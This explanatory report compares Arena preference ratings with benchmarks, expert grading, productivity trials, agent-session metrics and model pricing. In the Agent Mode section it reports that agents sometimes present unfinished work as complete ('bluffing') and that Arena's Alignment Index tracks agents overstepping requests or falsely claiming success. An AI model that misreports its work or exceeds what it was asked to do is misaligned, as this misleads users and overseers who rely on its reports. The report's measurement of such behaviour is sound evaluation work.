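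Ratings can track capability even though a single answer is weak evidence of it. In Fradkin and colleagues' data, models' average accuracy scores correlated at 0.66 with their scores on the Artificial Analysis index. But differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy, and the rest was variation among answers from the same model. A voter will therefore often see the better model give the worse answer, but this averages out over thousands of votes.

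### LLM judges as a substitute for voters

Because votes are slow to collect, many researchers have an LLM judge compare the answers instead. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how well this works by having five judges decide 4,000 Arena battles between nine models. They compared each judge's ranking with the voters' using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

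Nine models form 36 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered two pairs differently from the voters, for a τ of 0.89. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each ordered six differently (0.67), and GPT-6 Luna ordered 15 differently (0.17). A random order would differ on about 18. Haiku and Flash-Lite, which are small and cheap, therefore predicted the votes better than the larger Claude models. Han and Kim point out that this makes the two small models' preferences closer to those of Arena's voters, but not necessarily more correct. Opus may have penalized errors that the voters missed.

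GPT-6 Luna was also the judge for WildBench and Arena-Hard in *RSI Arena*, where its scores closely matched human ratings. The chatbots it judged there varied widely in quality, and on WildBench it graded each answer instead of picking a winner. A judge's success with one group of models is therefore weak evidence that it will rank another group well.

Collecting more verdicts can't correct a judge model's wrong preferences. Han and Kim studied 23 pairs of models in which voters clearly preferred one model. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, GPT-6 Luna failed to settle on the voters' choice in 16 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts per pair to settle on it in 22 pairs, whereas human voting needed 50 or more votes per pair in eight. A good judge can therefore need fewer verdicts than human voting, but researchers need human votes to find out which judges are good.

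Agreement between model judges doesn't prove which answer is better. According to Han and Kim, Arena had twelve models judge 1,460 battles, and even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of those votes were probably careless or unusual, so the judges were not necessarily wrong in the other 39.4%. But the judges are also biased toward their own answers, which Arena (2026) found they prefer 70% more often than people do.

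Don-Yehiya and colleagues found weaker agreement when they compared Arena-Hard's rankings of 22 models with Arena's. Arena-Hard saves money by comparing every model with a single reference model. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, τ ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the reference model and averaged 0.48, which means that 74% of pairs were in the same order. The researchers also had the same judge compare every possible pair of models, and the resulting ranking had an average τ of 0.90 with the single-reference rankings. Most of the disagreement with Arena therefore came from differences between the judge and the voters, not from using a single reference model.

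### Benchmarks built to agree with Arena

When designers build a benchmark to agree with Arena, that agreement is weaker evidence about capability. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 test questions and keeps the 100 whose results best match Arena's ranking. If Arena voters like long answers, this selection will favor questions that reward long answers, and the two rankings will agree partly because both reward length.

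Even though Arena-Hard uses Arena's own prompts, its 98.6% correlation did not last. The τ of 0.48 corresponds to a rank correlation of roughly 0.67. The judge, the models and the version of the test were different, so overfitting to the original ranking may not explain the whole drop. Still, a correlation measured when a benchmark is published can be a poor guide to later models. WildBench may have had a similar advantage in *RSI Arena*, because its prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and visitors to the human arena could draw questions from a bank taken mostly from the same collection.

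Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, made this kind of selection systematic. They started with more than 4,000 models' results on about 21,000 questions and gave each question a weight. A model's new score is

score = Σ (weight of question × model's result on question)

A computer adjusts the weights so that the preferred model has the higher score in as many pairs as possible. This is the Bradley–Terry fit with benchmark scores in place of strengths.

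The researchers learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on models with at least 70 billion parameters. The rank correlation with helpfulness rose from 0.15 to 0.71 on one measure of helpfulness, but from 0.04 to only 0.33 on another. Both measures came from reward models, programs that predict human preferences, so nobody has yet shown that the method works equally well for actual votes.

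A benchmark whose weights are calibrated to human preferences can be an easy way to forecast what people will prefer. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval for a similar purpose, to estimate a new model's rating while votes are still coming in. But a score calibrated to preferences can't provide an independent check on whether preference follows capability.

Agreement with Arena can also influence the choice of statistical method. When Maimon and colleagues replaced factor analysis with a related technique, principal component analysis, the correlation with Arena fell from 0.73 to 0.28. They count this drop in favor of factor analysis. That may be reasonable, but using agreement with Arena to judge the method makes the 0.73 less convincing as evidence that skills and preferences agree.

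### Why agreement fades near the top

Preference ratings and benchmark scores usually correlate highly when a comparison includes both very weak and very strong models. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. A 2023 model will lose to a 2026 model on a mathematics test and in a vote on which wrote the better birthday poem. A correlation across all models can't show whether the two measures still agree among models of similar capability, which is what someone choosing between the best current models needs to know.

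Statisticians call the problem range restriction. If r is the correlation across all models, the correlation in a narrower group is

r′ = k·r / √(1 − r² + k²·r²)

where k is the standard deviation of capability in the narrower group divided by its standard deviation across all models. The formula assumes that ratings rise in a straight line with capability and scatter around it equally at every level.

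Suppose the correlation is 0.9 across all models and the ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points. Differences in capability then account for a standard deviation of 90 points, and everything else, such as tone or chance, for about 44. Now take a group of leading models whose capability varies only a fifth as much. Capability accounts for 18 points, but everything else still accounts for 44. The correlation is

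18 / √(18² + 44²) ≈ 0.38

In the full group, the more capable of two randomly chosen models would have the higher rating about 86% of the time, compared with about 62% among the leaders. Voters in this example value capability just as much in both groups, but the leaders are so close in capability that other factors more often determine which model is rated higher.

The formula also works if we select models by rating, in which case k is the ratio of the spread of the selected models' ratings to the spread of all the ratings. The top fifteen ratings on Arena have a standard deviation of about ten points. If the standard deviation for the whole leaderboard were 100 points, an overall correlation of 0.9 would fall to about 0.2 among those fifteen. We should therefore expect Arena and a capability index to order the leading models quite differently, even if nobody has manipulated either one.

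### The rankings in November 2026

Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Six days later it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score. On Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon was first and Fable 5.2 was eighth, 25 points behind. Google, Anthropic and Meta made all of the top fifteen models. GPT-6.2 Astra's absence from the top fifteen is not by itself evidence that voters dislike it, because Arena may not have rated it yet. If Arena had rated it, its rating was no higher than 1,493.

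Fable 5.2's position is more informative because we can compare it with other Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6, a much earlier model, was one point ahead at high reasoning effort. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which has a capability score of 154 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, was only 16 places behind. Twenty points is a large gap on that index. If Gemini 3 Pro scored 50% on a benchmark with the same slope as in the earlier example, Fable 5.2 should score more than 98%.

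Two older OpenAI models ranked above the later GPT-5.2, which was 108th at its high reasoning setting. GPT-4.5 Preview, from February 2025, was 96th, and a version of ChatGPT-4o from March 2025 was 101st.

Chance could easily explain the order of the three OpenAI models. Even at the top of the leaderboard, where ratings are more spread out, 14 places cover only 34 points, so the 12 places between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 probably cover about ten points. But overlapping confidence intervals don't explain why the newer model lacks a clear lead. Chance is a weaker explanation for Carbon's lead over Fable 5.2. If both ratings had a confidence interval of ±10, the interval for the difference would be about ±14, well short of the 25-point lead. With only 1,000 votes for each model, it would be about ±28, and the lead could be due to chance.

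The date of the votes also matters for close rankings. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* listed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,451 and Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning at 1,446, sharing first place. By November 2026 their order had reversed, with Opus 4.1 in 86th place and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95th. New votes, different opponents or changes to Arena's method could each have caused the reversal. Similar shifts could reorder the OpenAI models, but they are unlikely to matter much for Carbon and Fable 5.2, which are both recent.

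Easy prompts better explain why the gaps are so small. In *RSI Arena*, the most common requests were for analysis, explanations, facts and advice, and any good model can handle many of these. Suppose two models answer 90% of prompts equally well, and the more capable one wins 80% of battles on the other 10%. It wins 53% overall, a lead of just 21 rating points. To take the lead, the less capable model would need another advantage, such as a more appealing style. If that style won it 54% of the battles on easy prompts, the more capable model would win only 49.4% overall.

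Arena's ratings already adjust for length and formatting, so any remaining effect of style would have to come from something else, such as tone or directness. Comparing models with and without extended reasoning gives some evidence of such an effect. Reasoning can greatly improve benchmark scores. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it raised NVIDIA Instruct's MMLU-Pro score from 64.3% to 81.7%. But its effect on Arena ranks varies by developer, as these pairs from the November leaderboard show.

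| Model | Rank with reasoning | Rank without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 128 | 153 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 169 | 186 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 165 | 141 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 173 | 136 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 208 | 174 |

The Claude models did better with reasoning and the others did worse. Alibaba trained the two versions of each Qwen model separately, so they differ in more than reasoning. Still, a model can probably get better at hard problems while its ordinary answers become less appealing, and most votes probably depend on the ordinary answers.

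Comparing the same models on hard prompts alone would help separate these explanations. If easy prompts are hiding Fable 5.2's advantage, Carbon's lead should shrink on hard ones. If Carbon keeps its full lead, then either voters prefer something about its answers even on hard prompts, or Epoch AI's benchmarks measure skills that Arena's visitors rarely need.

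## Whether preferred models do better work

People vote on Arena before they have used the answer for anything, and most benchmarks involve no user. A few experiments have followed people through a whole task and recorded both what they liked and how well they did.

### Preferences compared with finished tasks

*The RealHumanEval* study randomly assigned 213 programmers to seven conditions in 2024, according to *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024). At the time, AI coding tools mostly completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat window. One group worked without AI, three had autocomplete from different models, and three had chat versions of the same models. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's CodeLlama. Most tasks were in Python, with test cases to check whether the code worked.

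*The RealHumanEval* (2024) measured productivity by how long tasks took and how many each programmer completed. It measured preference by how often programmers accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat. These preference measures correlated with how helpful programmers thought the model was, but not necessarily with their productivity. Benchmark scores were a better guide to productivity. Models that scored higher generally made programmers more productive, although the gains were not proportional to the gaps in scores.

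A programmer accepts a suggestion because it looks right. If it contains a bug that takes ten minutes to find, the acceptance still counts in the model's favor. The study used models that are now very old, and current tools write and run whole programs, so its effect sizes are weak evidence about today's models. But companies can still collect acceptances far more easily than they can measure time saved, so it is still easy to mistake a high acceptance rate for time saved.

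*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) used a judgment closer to an Arena vote. Its 126 participants worked through 300 multi-step questions with plans written by language models. The researchers recorded which of two plans people preferred and which one led more people to the right answer. Most people preferred the less helpful plan on 129 questions (43%), so following the majority was only a little better than choosing at random.

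One question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand cricket team. People preferred a plan to look this up in a single search, but when one of them tried it, the search led to an irrelevant page. The other plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it answered correctly. In a calculation problem, most people chose the plan to add before dividing, which is common advice. That plan led to the right answer 30% of the time, compared with 100% for the plan they rejected.

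Only a handful of people tried each plan, so luck probably decided which of two similar plans counted as more helpful. That would push the 43% toward 50% even if people were good judges. Luck is less likely to explain the large differences. A plausible cause is that a short or familiar plan looks easy to follow, and its flaw appears only when somebody carries it out.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

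People can misjudge how much a tool helped them even after finishing the work. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026) describes a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The trial covered 246 real tasks done by 16 experienced open-source developers, and METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

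The trial compared working with AI and working without it, so it tested how well people judge their own speed, not whether they can tell which of two models is better. Seeing two answers side by side may make it easier to judge which model is better. But the difference between two good models is probably much smaller than the difference between having AI and not having it, and these developers were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower.

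The 19% is also out of date. METR began a new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the original developers' time by 18% (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and the new developers' time by 4% (interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the 18% as an established productivity gain, because METR considers the data unreliable.

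The main problem with METR's trial was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI saves 90% of the time on two of them and nothing on the rest. AI would save 18% of the total time, but if the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial will show no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. Developers who ran several agents at once could not say clearly how long each task took.

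METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before. People also seem to have some idea of where AI helps, even if they are poor at judging how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

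Later evidence suggests much larger effects. Epoch AI asked three frontier models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change to OpenAI's Codex software without AI. By their estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of working days. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Starting from this figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree. Both estimates depend on how much a given amount of code is worth, and neither shows whether developers prefer the model that helps them most.

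### What professionals prefer

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, also uses blind comparisons, but the judges are professionals and the tasks come from their occupations. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work and produced a deliverable for each, such as a legal brief, a care plan or a spreadsheet. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's deliverable with the human one without knowing which was which.

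GDPval graders spent more than an hour on each comparison, on average. On Arena, the person who wrote the prompt votes, usually on a message or two, and doesn't have to read to the end. Arena voters know what they wanted, while GDPval graders can learn this only from the written brief. But the graders are much better placed to notice that a contract lacks a clause or that a spreadsheet adds up the wrong column.

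In GDPval's first results, the graders rated Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the professional in 48% of comparisons, the highest share of any model. GPT-5 achieved 39% and GPT-4o 12%. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2. Arena's voters rate these OpenAI models almost equally. On the text leaderboard in November 2026, GPT-5 was 113th, close behind GPT-5.2 and a ChatGPT version of GPT-4o. GDPval and Arena tested different versions of GPT-4o, but that is unlikely to explain such a large disagreement. GDPval's tasks require long pieces of work that GPT-4o often could not produce, whereas all three models can handle most chat requests.

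Experts also respond to appearance. OpenAI noted that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on looks, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Good slides are part of the job in a client presentation, so this is not necessarily a bias, but it means GDPval measures expert preference and not only correctness.

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval with a language model as the judge. In June 2026, its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first with 1,890 points and GPT-5.5 second with 1,769. The scale works like chess ratings, so a gap of that size means Opus should win about two-thirds of comparisons between them. The ratings depend on the judge model's preferences, and model judges tend to favor their own answers. Artificial Analysis also repeats an early GDPval finding that models could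 do certain tasks about 100 times faster than experts and at a fraction of the cost. That figure leaves out the time a person needs to check and fix the result.

A model can win most comparisons and still rarely finish a job. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set the record. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3% of the projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The projects differ from GDPval's tasks, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, a client who needed a finished animation would have learned little from Opus's usual wins over GPT-5.5, because both models failed on more than 90% of the projects.

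### Arena's move to agent sessions

Arena now also measures models as they work. In its Agent Mode, a model plans a job and carries it out with tools such as web search, file editing and the bash command line. The leaderboard for these sessions opened in June 2026. Arena counted 160,480 tasks in one week. Code writing made up 17.5% of them, research 10.8%, planning 10.6%, image and video work 10.2%, and document creation 9.1%. Sessions averaged more than 16 tool calls.

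There is no second answer to compare, so Arena cannot use the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns a model to each session at random and measures what happens:

effect of a model = average outcome in its sessions − average outcome for a typical model

If users confirmed that one model completed 72% of tasks and a typical model completed 60%, the first model's effect would be 12 percentage points. Random assignment prevents people from giving their hardest jobs to the models they trust most, which would make those models look worse. Arena gives more weight to recent sessions and, unlike in battles, does not reveal the model's name after the user gives feedback.

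Arena calculates the effect separately for four signals and averages them with equal weight:

- **Task Completion** uses the user's last click on the approve or disapprove button for a task.
- **Praise vs Complaint** checks whether the user's messages contain more explicit praise than complaint.
- **Steerability** measures how well the model follows the user's corrections and how rarely it needs them.
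- **Bash Reliability** measures how often a command fails because of the model's own mistake.

Arena has already corrected two of these. Steerability originally counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model that needed ten corrections and got eight right would score 80%, while one that needed two and got one right would score 50%, despite making far fewer mistakes. Since 30 September, according to Arena's changelog, the score has covered every turn that can be judged, so getting something right the first time counts. Bash Reliability similarly measured only how quickly a model recovered from an error, so avoiding errors did not improve the score. Since 12 October it has counted failures per command, and a language model decides which failures were the agent's fault.

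Most of this is still user opinion, but it is better informed than an ordinary vote because the user has usually seen the files, perhaps run the program, and asked for changes. Bash Reliability doesn't depend on the user's opinion, but a model can run every command correctly and still build the wrong thing.

The approval button has two weaknesses that random assignment does not remove. Many users may leave without clicking, and a frustrating model might drive away those who would have disapproved. Users can also approve unfinished work. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls bluffing. Approval from a user who believes the claim raises the model's Task Completion score.

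Arena's October ranking, the Alignment Index, directly measures how often agents overstep requests, misattribute statements or falsely claim to have finished. It is a useful check on Task Completion because, if a model scores well on completion but often falsely claims success, some of its approvals are probably undeserved.

### How the agent rankings differ from the votes

The difference between models can be large. Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 20.35% above a typical model and GPT-6 Luna, on its lowest reasoning setting, at 4.80% below.

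The clearest comparison with voting is in programming. Arena has a text ranking based only on prompts about software and IT services, and its *Coding Index* (2026) covers coding work in Agent Mode. Only five models are in the top fifteen of both. The table shows those five and Claude Fable 5.2, as of 22 November. The two rankings use different scales, so only the order of the models is comparable.

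| Model and reasoning setting | Votes on software prompts | Coding Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1st (1,549) | 7th (1,291) |
| Gemini 4 Neon (extra high) | 4th (1,541) | 4th (1,327) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 9th (1,534) | 5th (1,315) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 11th (1,531) | 13th (1,241) |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 15th (1,527) | 8th (1,279) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | below 15th | 1st (1,487) |

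Fable 5.2 leads the Coding Index by 107 points, while the next fourteen models are spread over only 151. But on software prompts in Arena's text ranking, Carbon is at least 22 points ahead of Fable 5.2, almost as much as its 25-point lead across all prompts. Counting only votes on software prompts therefore does not show Fable 5.2's coding advantage. Many of these prompts may be too easy to reveal a difference between the two models, or voters may read the code without running it. In Agent Mode, Fable 5.2 typically spends an hour on a coding task, which gives it far more chances to succeed or fail than a single reply does.

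A capability index would not have predicted the Coding Index result either. Epoch AI found GPT-6.2 Astra about level with Fable 5.2 in November, but Astra is sixth on the Coding Index, 174 points behind. Coding Index scores depend on how a model behaves over a long session with a user and with Arena's set of tools, so a company that uses other software might see a different order.

Fable 5.2 leads the Coding Index, but users confirm success about equally often with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. On Task Completion, Sonnet 5.5 has 1,346 points, Fable 5.2 has 1,338 and Opus 5.5 has 1,334. If the index is a plain average of its four signals, Fable 5.2 must average about 1,537 on the other three, compared with 1,395 for Opus 5.5. Its lead therefore comes from more praise, fewer corrections or fewer failed commands. These can save the user time and annoyance, but someone who cares only whether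 the job gets done has much less reason to choose Fable 5.2.

Votes and performance also seem to disagree on office work, but the evidence is weaker. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, Fable 5.2 at its high setting scores 1,676 points for knowledge work and Meta's Muse Wonder scores 1,659. Arena's text voters put Muse Wonder ten points ahead of Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting. Both gaps are small, and the difference in settings could explain part of the reversal.

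### When a quick judgment is enough

A quick judgment predicts success best when people can tell whether an answer is good by reading it. Someone who asks for a friendlier email or a joke can see right away whether the email is friendlier or the joke is funny. Quick judgments also predict success well when failures are obvious, such as a refusal, an answer in the wrong language or a web page that doesn't load. For these requests, a vote may be a better measure than any benchmark.

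Preference ratings work poorly when people use the answer to do something else. The flaws in the plans appeared only when people followed them, and a bug may appear only when a program runs on unusual data. Advice about health, law or money can take months to prove right or wrong. A reader can judge whether a research summary is clear but has to open the sources to know whether it is accurate.

Preference votes can understate differences in reliability if voters don't notice failures. Suppose two coding models write equally attractive answers, but one fails on 10% of tasks and the other on 20%. Suppose also that voters prefer answers that work and choose at random when they see no difference. If they caught every failure, the more reliable model would win 55% of comparisons and lead by 35 rating points. If they caught only a quarter of failures, it would win just over 51% and lead by about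 nine points. The less reliable model could close that gap with a slightly more appealing style.

More time and expertise help people notice a larger share of failures. A professional who spends an hour grading, or a user who has a long session with an agent, should notice much more than someone who glances at two replies. Both would still miss some failures, and METR's first trial showed that even experienced people who have finished the work can be wrong about whether a tool helped them. For this kind of work, somebody has to measure the outcome directly, by running the tests, timing the job or checking whether the client accepted the result.

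## Ratings, prices and what customers choose

Anyone who pays for a language model has to decide how much more to spend on answers that people like better. They can rule out any model that isn't on the price–rating frontier. A model is on the frontier if no cheaper model has an equal or higher rating and no equally priced model has a higher one.

Arena publishes a frontier that combines its text ratings with the median cost of a task. On 22 November 2026 it contained ten models. The table shows six of them, plus Claude Fable 5.2, which was not on the frontier.

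| Model | Rating | Median cost per task | Gemini 4 Carbon's expected wins in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | $0.05 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | $0.03 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,498 | $0.01 | 54 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,481 | $0.01 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | $0.01 | 63 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | $0.01 | 78 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (not on the frontier) | 1,502 | $0.24 | 54 |

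Carbon has a higher rating than Fable 5.2 and costs about a fifth as much per task, so a buyer who cared only about rating and price would never choose Fable 5.2. The choice between Carbon and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, is harder. Carbon leads by 46 points, so it should win about 57 of 100 battles between them. A hundred typical tasks would cost about $5 with Carbon and about $1 with MiMo.

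Eight of the ten frontier models are listed at a cost of one cent. Rounding hides the differences between them, since each must be slightly cheaper than the one rated above it to be on the frontier. Arena also lacks enough cost data for 315 of its 427 models, some of which might belong on the frontier.

A one-point change in a rating can move a model on or off the frontier. On 18 November, Arena's frontier included Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which had a rating of 1,498 and cost two cents a task. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cost less, then gained one point and matched Muse Spark's rating, so Muse Spark dropped off. One point is well within the margin of error, so a model just off the frontier may be as good a buy as one on it. But chance can't explain why Fable 5.2 costs almost five times as much as Carbon.

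### Token price, task cost and the provider's own cost

The frontier changes if we use the price per token instead of the cost per task. Gemini 4 Neon, rated 1,512, joins it because its tokens are cheaper than Carbon's, and Argon drops off because Carbon has a higher rating at the same price per token. Neon is not on the frontier by cost per task because it uses far more tokens. The cost per task is the better guide to a customer's bill.

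How long a model reasons can affect the cost of a task more than its list price does. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 share a blended price of $40, but the median task cost 14 cents with Fable 5 at its high reasoning setting and 46 cents with Fable 5.1 at its maximum. Their ratings in everyday chat were nearly the same, at 1,504 and 1,502, though the extra spending may have produced better answers to difficult questions.

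Even the median cost per task can mislead a company planning a budget. Suppose 90 tasks cost one cent each and ten long ones cost a dollar each. The median is one cent, but the total bill depends on the average, which is about 11 cents.

The provider's own cost is what it spends on chips, electricity and staff to produce an answer. Developers rarely publish this, but the prices of open-weight models help outsiders estimate it, because any company with enough hardware can run one and sell access. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found 16 companies selling access to DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Competition among those 16 should push the model's price toward the cost of running it. The price of a closed model also has to help pay for training, so a low price for an open model does not prove that its developer builds models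 more efficiently.

Some low prices are also temporary. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that two heavily used models became more expensive after customers had adopted them at promotional launch prices. One was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which rose in price in August 2026 and is still on Arena's frontier.

### The falling price of a fixed rating

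Arena's table describes a single day, but it includes old models, so it gives a rough idea of how prices have changed since 2023. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in March 2023, now ranks 307th, below Granite 4.1 8B, a small open model from IBM with a median cost of about a cent or less. GPT-4 originally cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, so a 200-token question and an 800-token answer cost about five cents. A typical task with Gemini 4 Carbon costs the same today, and Carbon should beat GPT-4 in at least 78 of 100 battles.

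Researchers have measured the trend more carefully, but with benchmark scores instead of Arena ratings. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tracked the cheapest model at each level of the Artificial Analysis index. They found that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026) report roughly the same fall in the journal version.

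Zhang and colleagues estimated a much slower decline. They used a hedonic regression, which estimates how much capability, speed and other traits contribute to a model's price, then tracks the price of a model with fixed traits over time. That price fell by 71% a year between early 2024 and October 2026, a rate that reduces it to about a twelfth in two years.

Different methods probably explain much of the gap between the two studies, though they also cover different periods. Demirer and colleagues follow the cheapest model at each level, so one very cheap model with good test scores can move the whole trend. Zhang and colleagues give more weight to the models that customers use most, so their figure better reflects what buyers experienced.

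*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. The price of a fixed level of quality probably fell faster, because models within a tier also improved. For example, an economy model from 2026 is much better than one from 2023.

Most of the decline comes from new models, because developers seldom cut the price of an old one. In Zhang and colleagues' data, list prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks in which a model was on sale, and popular models had price increases as often as cuts. A customer who stays with the same closed model therefore gains little from the trend. More developers are also competing on price and quality. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) draws a similar frontier of performance against price, on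 which the number of developers rose from two to eight in three years.

Customers have used much of the saving to buy better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token was fairly stable during 2025, while the capability score of the model used for the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the average price paid fell by 17% a year, compared with 71% for models of fixed quality.

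None of these studies follows the price of a fixed Arena rating. Looking up the cheapest model with that rating each year would give a wrong answer, because an unchanged model's rating can shift over time. In 2023 Arena's founders rated the March version of GPT-4 at 1,201. It now ranks a little below Granite, which is rated 1,305, so its rating is probably close to 1,300. Someone who used 1,201 as the fixed rating would therefore be comparing GPT-4 with a current model about 100 points weaker.

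It is safer to take both ratings from the same table and look up each model's launch price. The comparison is still approximate, because many of the older model's votes come from earlier voters and from matchups against weaker opponents.

### How buyers respond to price and capability

The studies by Demirer et al., Zhang et al. and Nagle and Yue all use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models through a single connection. Zhang et al. report that its weekly traffic grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Its customers are mostly software developers, who can switch models by changing one piece of text, and about half of the classified traffic is programming. The data exclude consumer apps such as ChatGPT and large companies that negotiate their own contracts. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under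 1% of the market for this kind of access.

Most of these customers do not use the most capable model. Demirer and colleagues report that in December 2025 about 90% of tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less on the Artificial Analysis index, when the best model scored above 0.7. The average score of the models used was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimization, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. Demirer and colleagues see these differences as evidence that customers pay more for capability in high-stakes work. The low price for legal work doesn't fit that explanation, since a legal mistake can be far more expensive than a badly optimized web page.

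Demirer and colleagues also had data on companies using Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In any given month, more than half of these companies used only one model. Most of the others did over 90% of their work with one model, which suggests that they were trying out alternatives rather than choosing a different model for each task.

Economists measure buyers' response to price with an elasticity, the percentage change in usage for each 1% change in price. Estimates depend on which products a study compares. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, plots usage against price for different models and finds almost no relationship. But better models tend to cost more and attract more customers, so this comparison hides the effect of price.

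*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, uses Arena ratings to adjust for quality. It groups each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products because the prices of individual models barely changed. Demirer and colleagues instead compare companies that sell the same open model, so model quality can't explain the differences in usage.

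| Study | What it compares | Extra usage with a 10% lower price |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Different models, without adjusting for quality | 0.5–0.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Different models, adjusting for capability and other traits | about 7% |
| Lisk | Groups of models from each developer | about 8% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Different sellers of the same open model | about 11% |

Buyers respond most to price when the products are nearly identical. Part of the 11% is automatic, because OpenRouter's software sends many requests to cheaper sellers unless the customer chooses a seller. The 11% also can't be used to predict how many customers would leave Claude for Gemini after a price change.

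Zhang and colleagues estimate how buyers trade capability against price. For each version of a model, they assume that

ln(version's share / share of other traffic) = θ × capability − λ × ln(price) + other traits

The other traffic goes to free models and to those without benchmark data. Capability comes from benchmarks and is measured in standard deviations. The estimates are 2.74 for θ, which measures how strongly usage responds to capability, and 0.69 for λ, which measures how strongly it responds to price. A version that is one standard deviation more capable than another with the same price and other traits should have about 15 times the usage (e^2.74). Doubling a version's price would reduce its usage by about 38% relative to the other traffic, and an extra 0.17 standard deviations of capability would make up for that.

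The price estimate is less reliable than the capability estimate because Zhang and colleagues could not find an event that changed prices but was unrelated to quality. If expensive models have advantages that the data miss, buyers are more sensitive to price than the estimate suggests. The capability estimate changed by only 5% when the researchers allowed for changes in each developer's popularity, and by up to 11% when they used the Epoch Capabilities Index. Capability mattered most in programming (θ = 3.0) and least in trivia (θ = 0.5).

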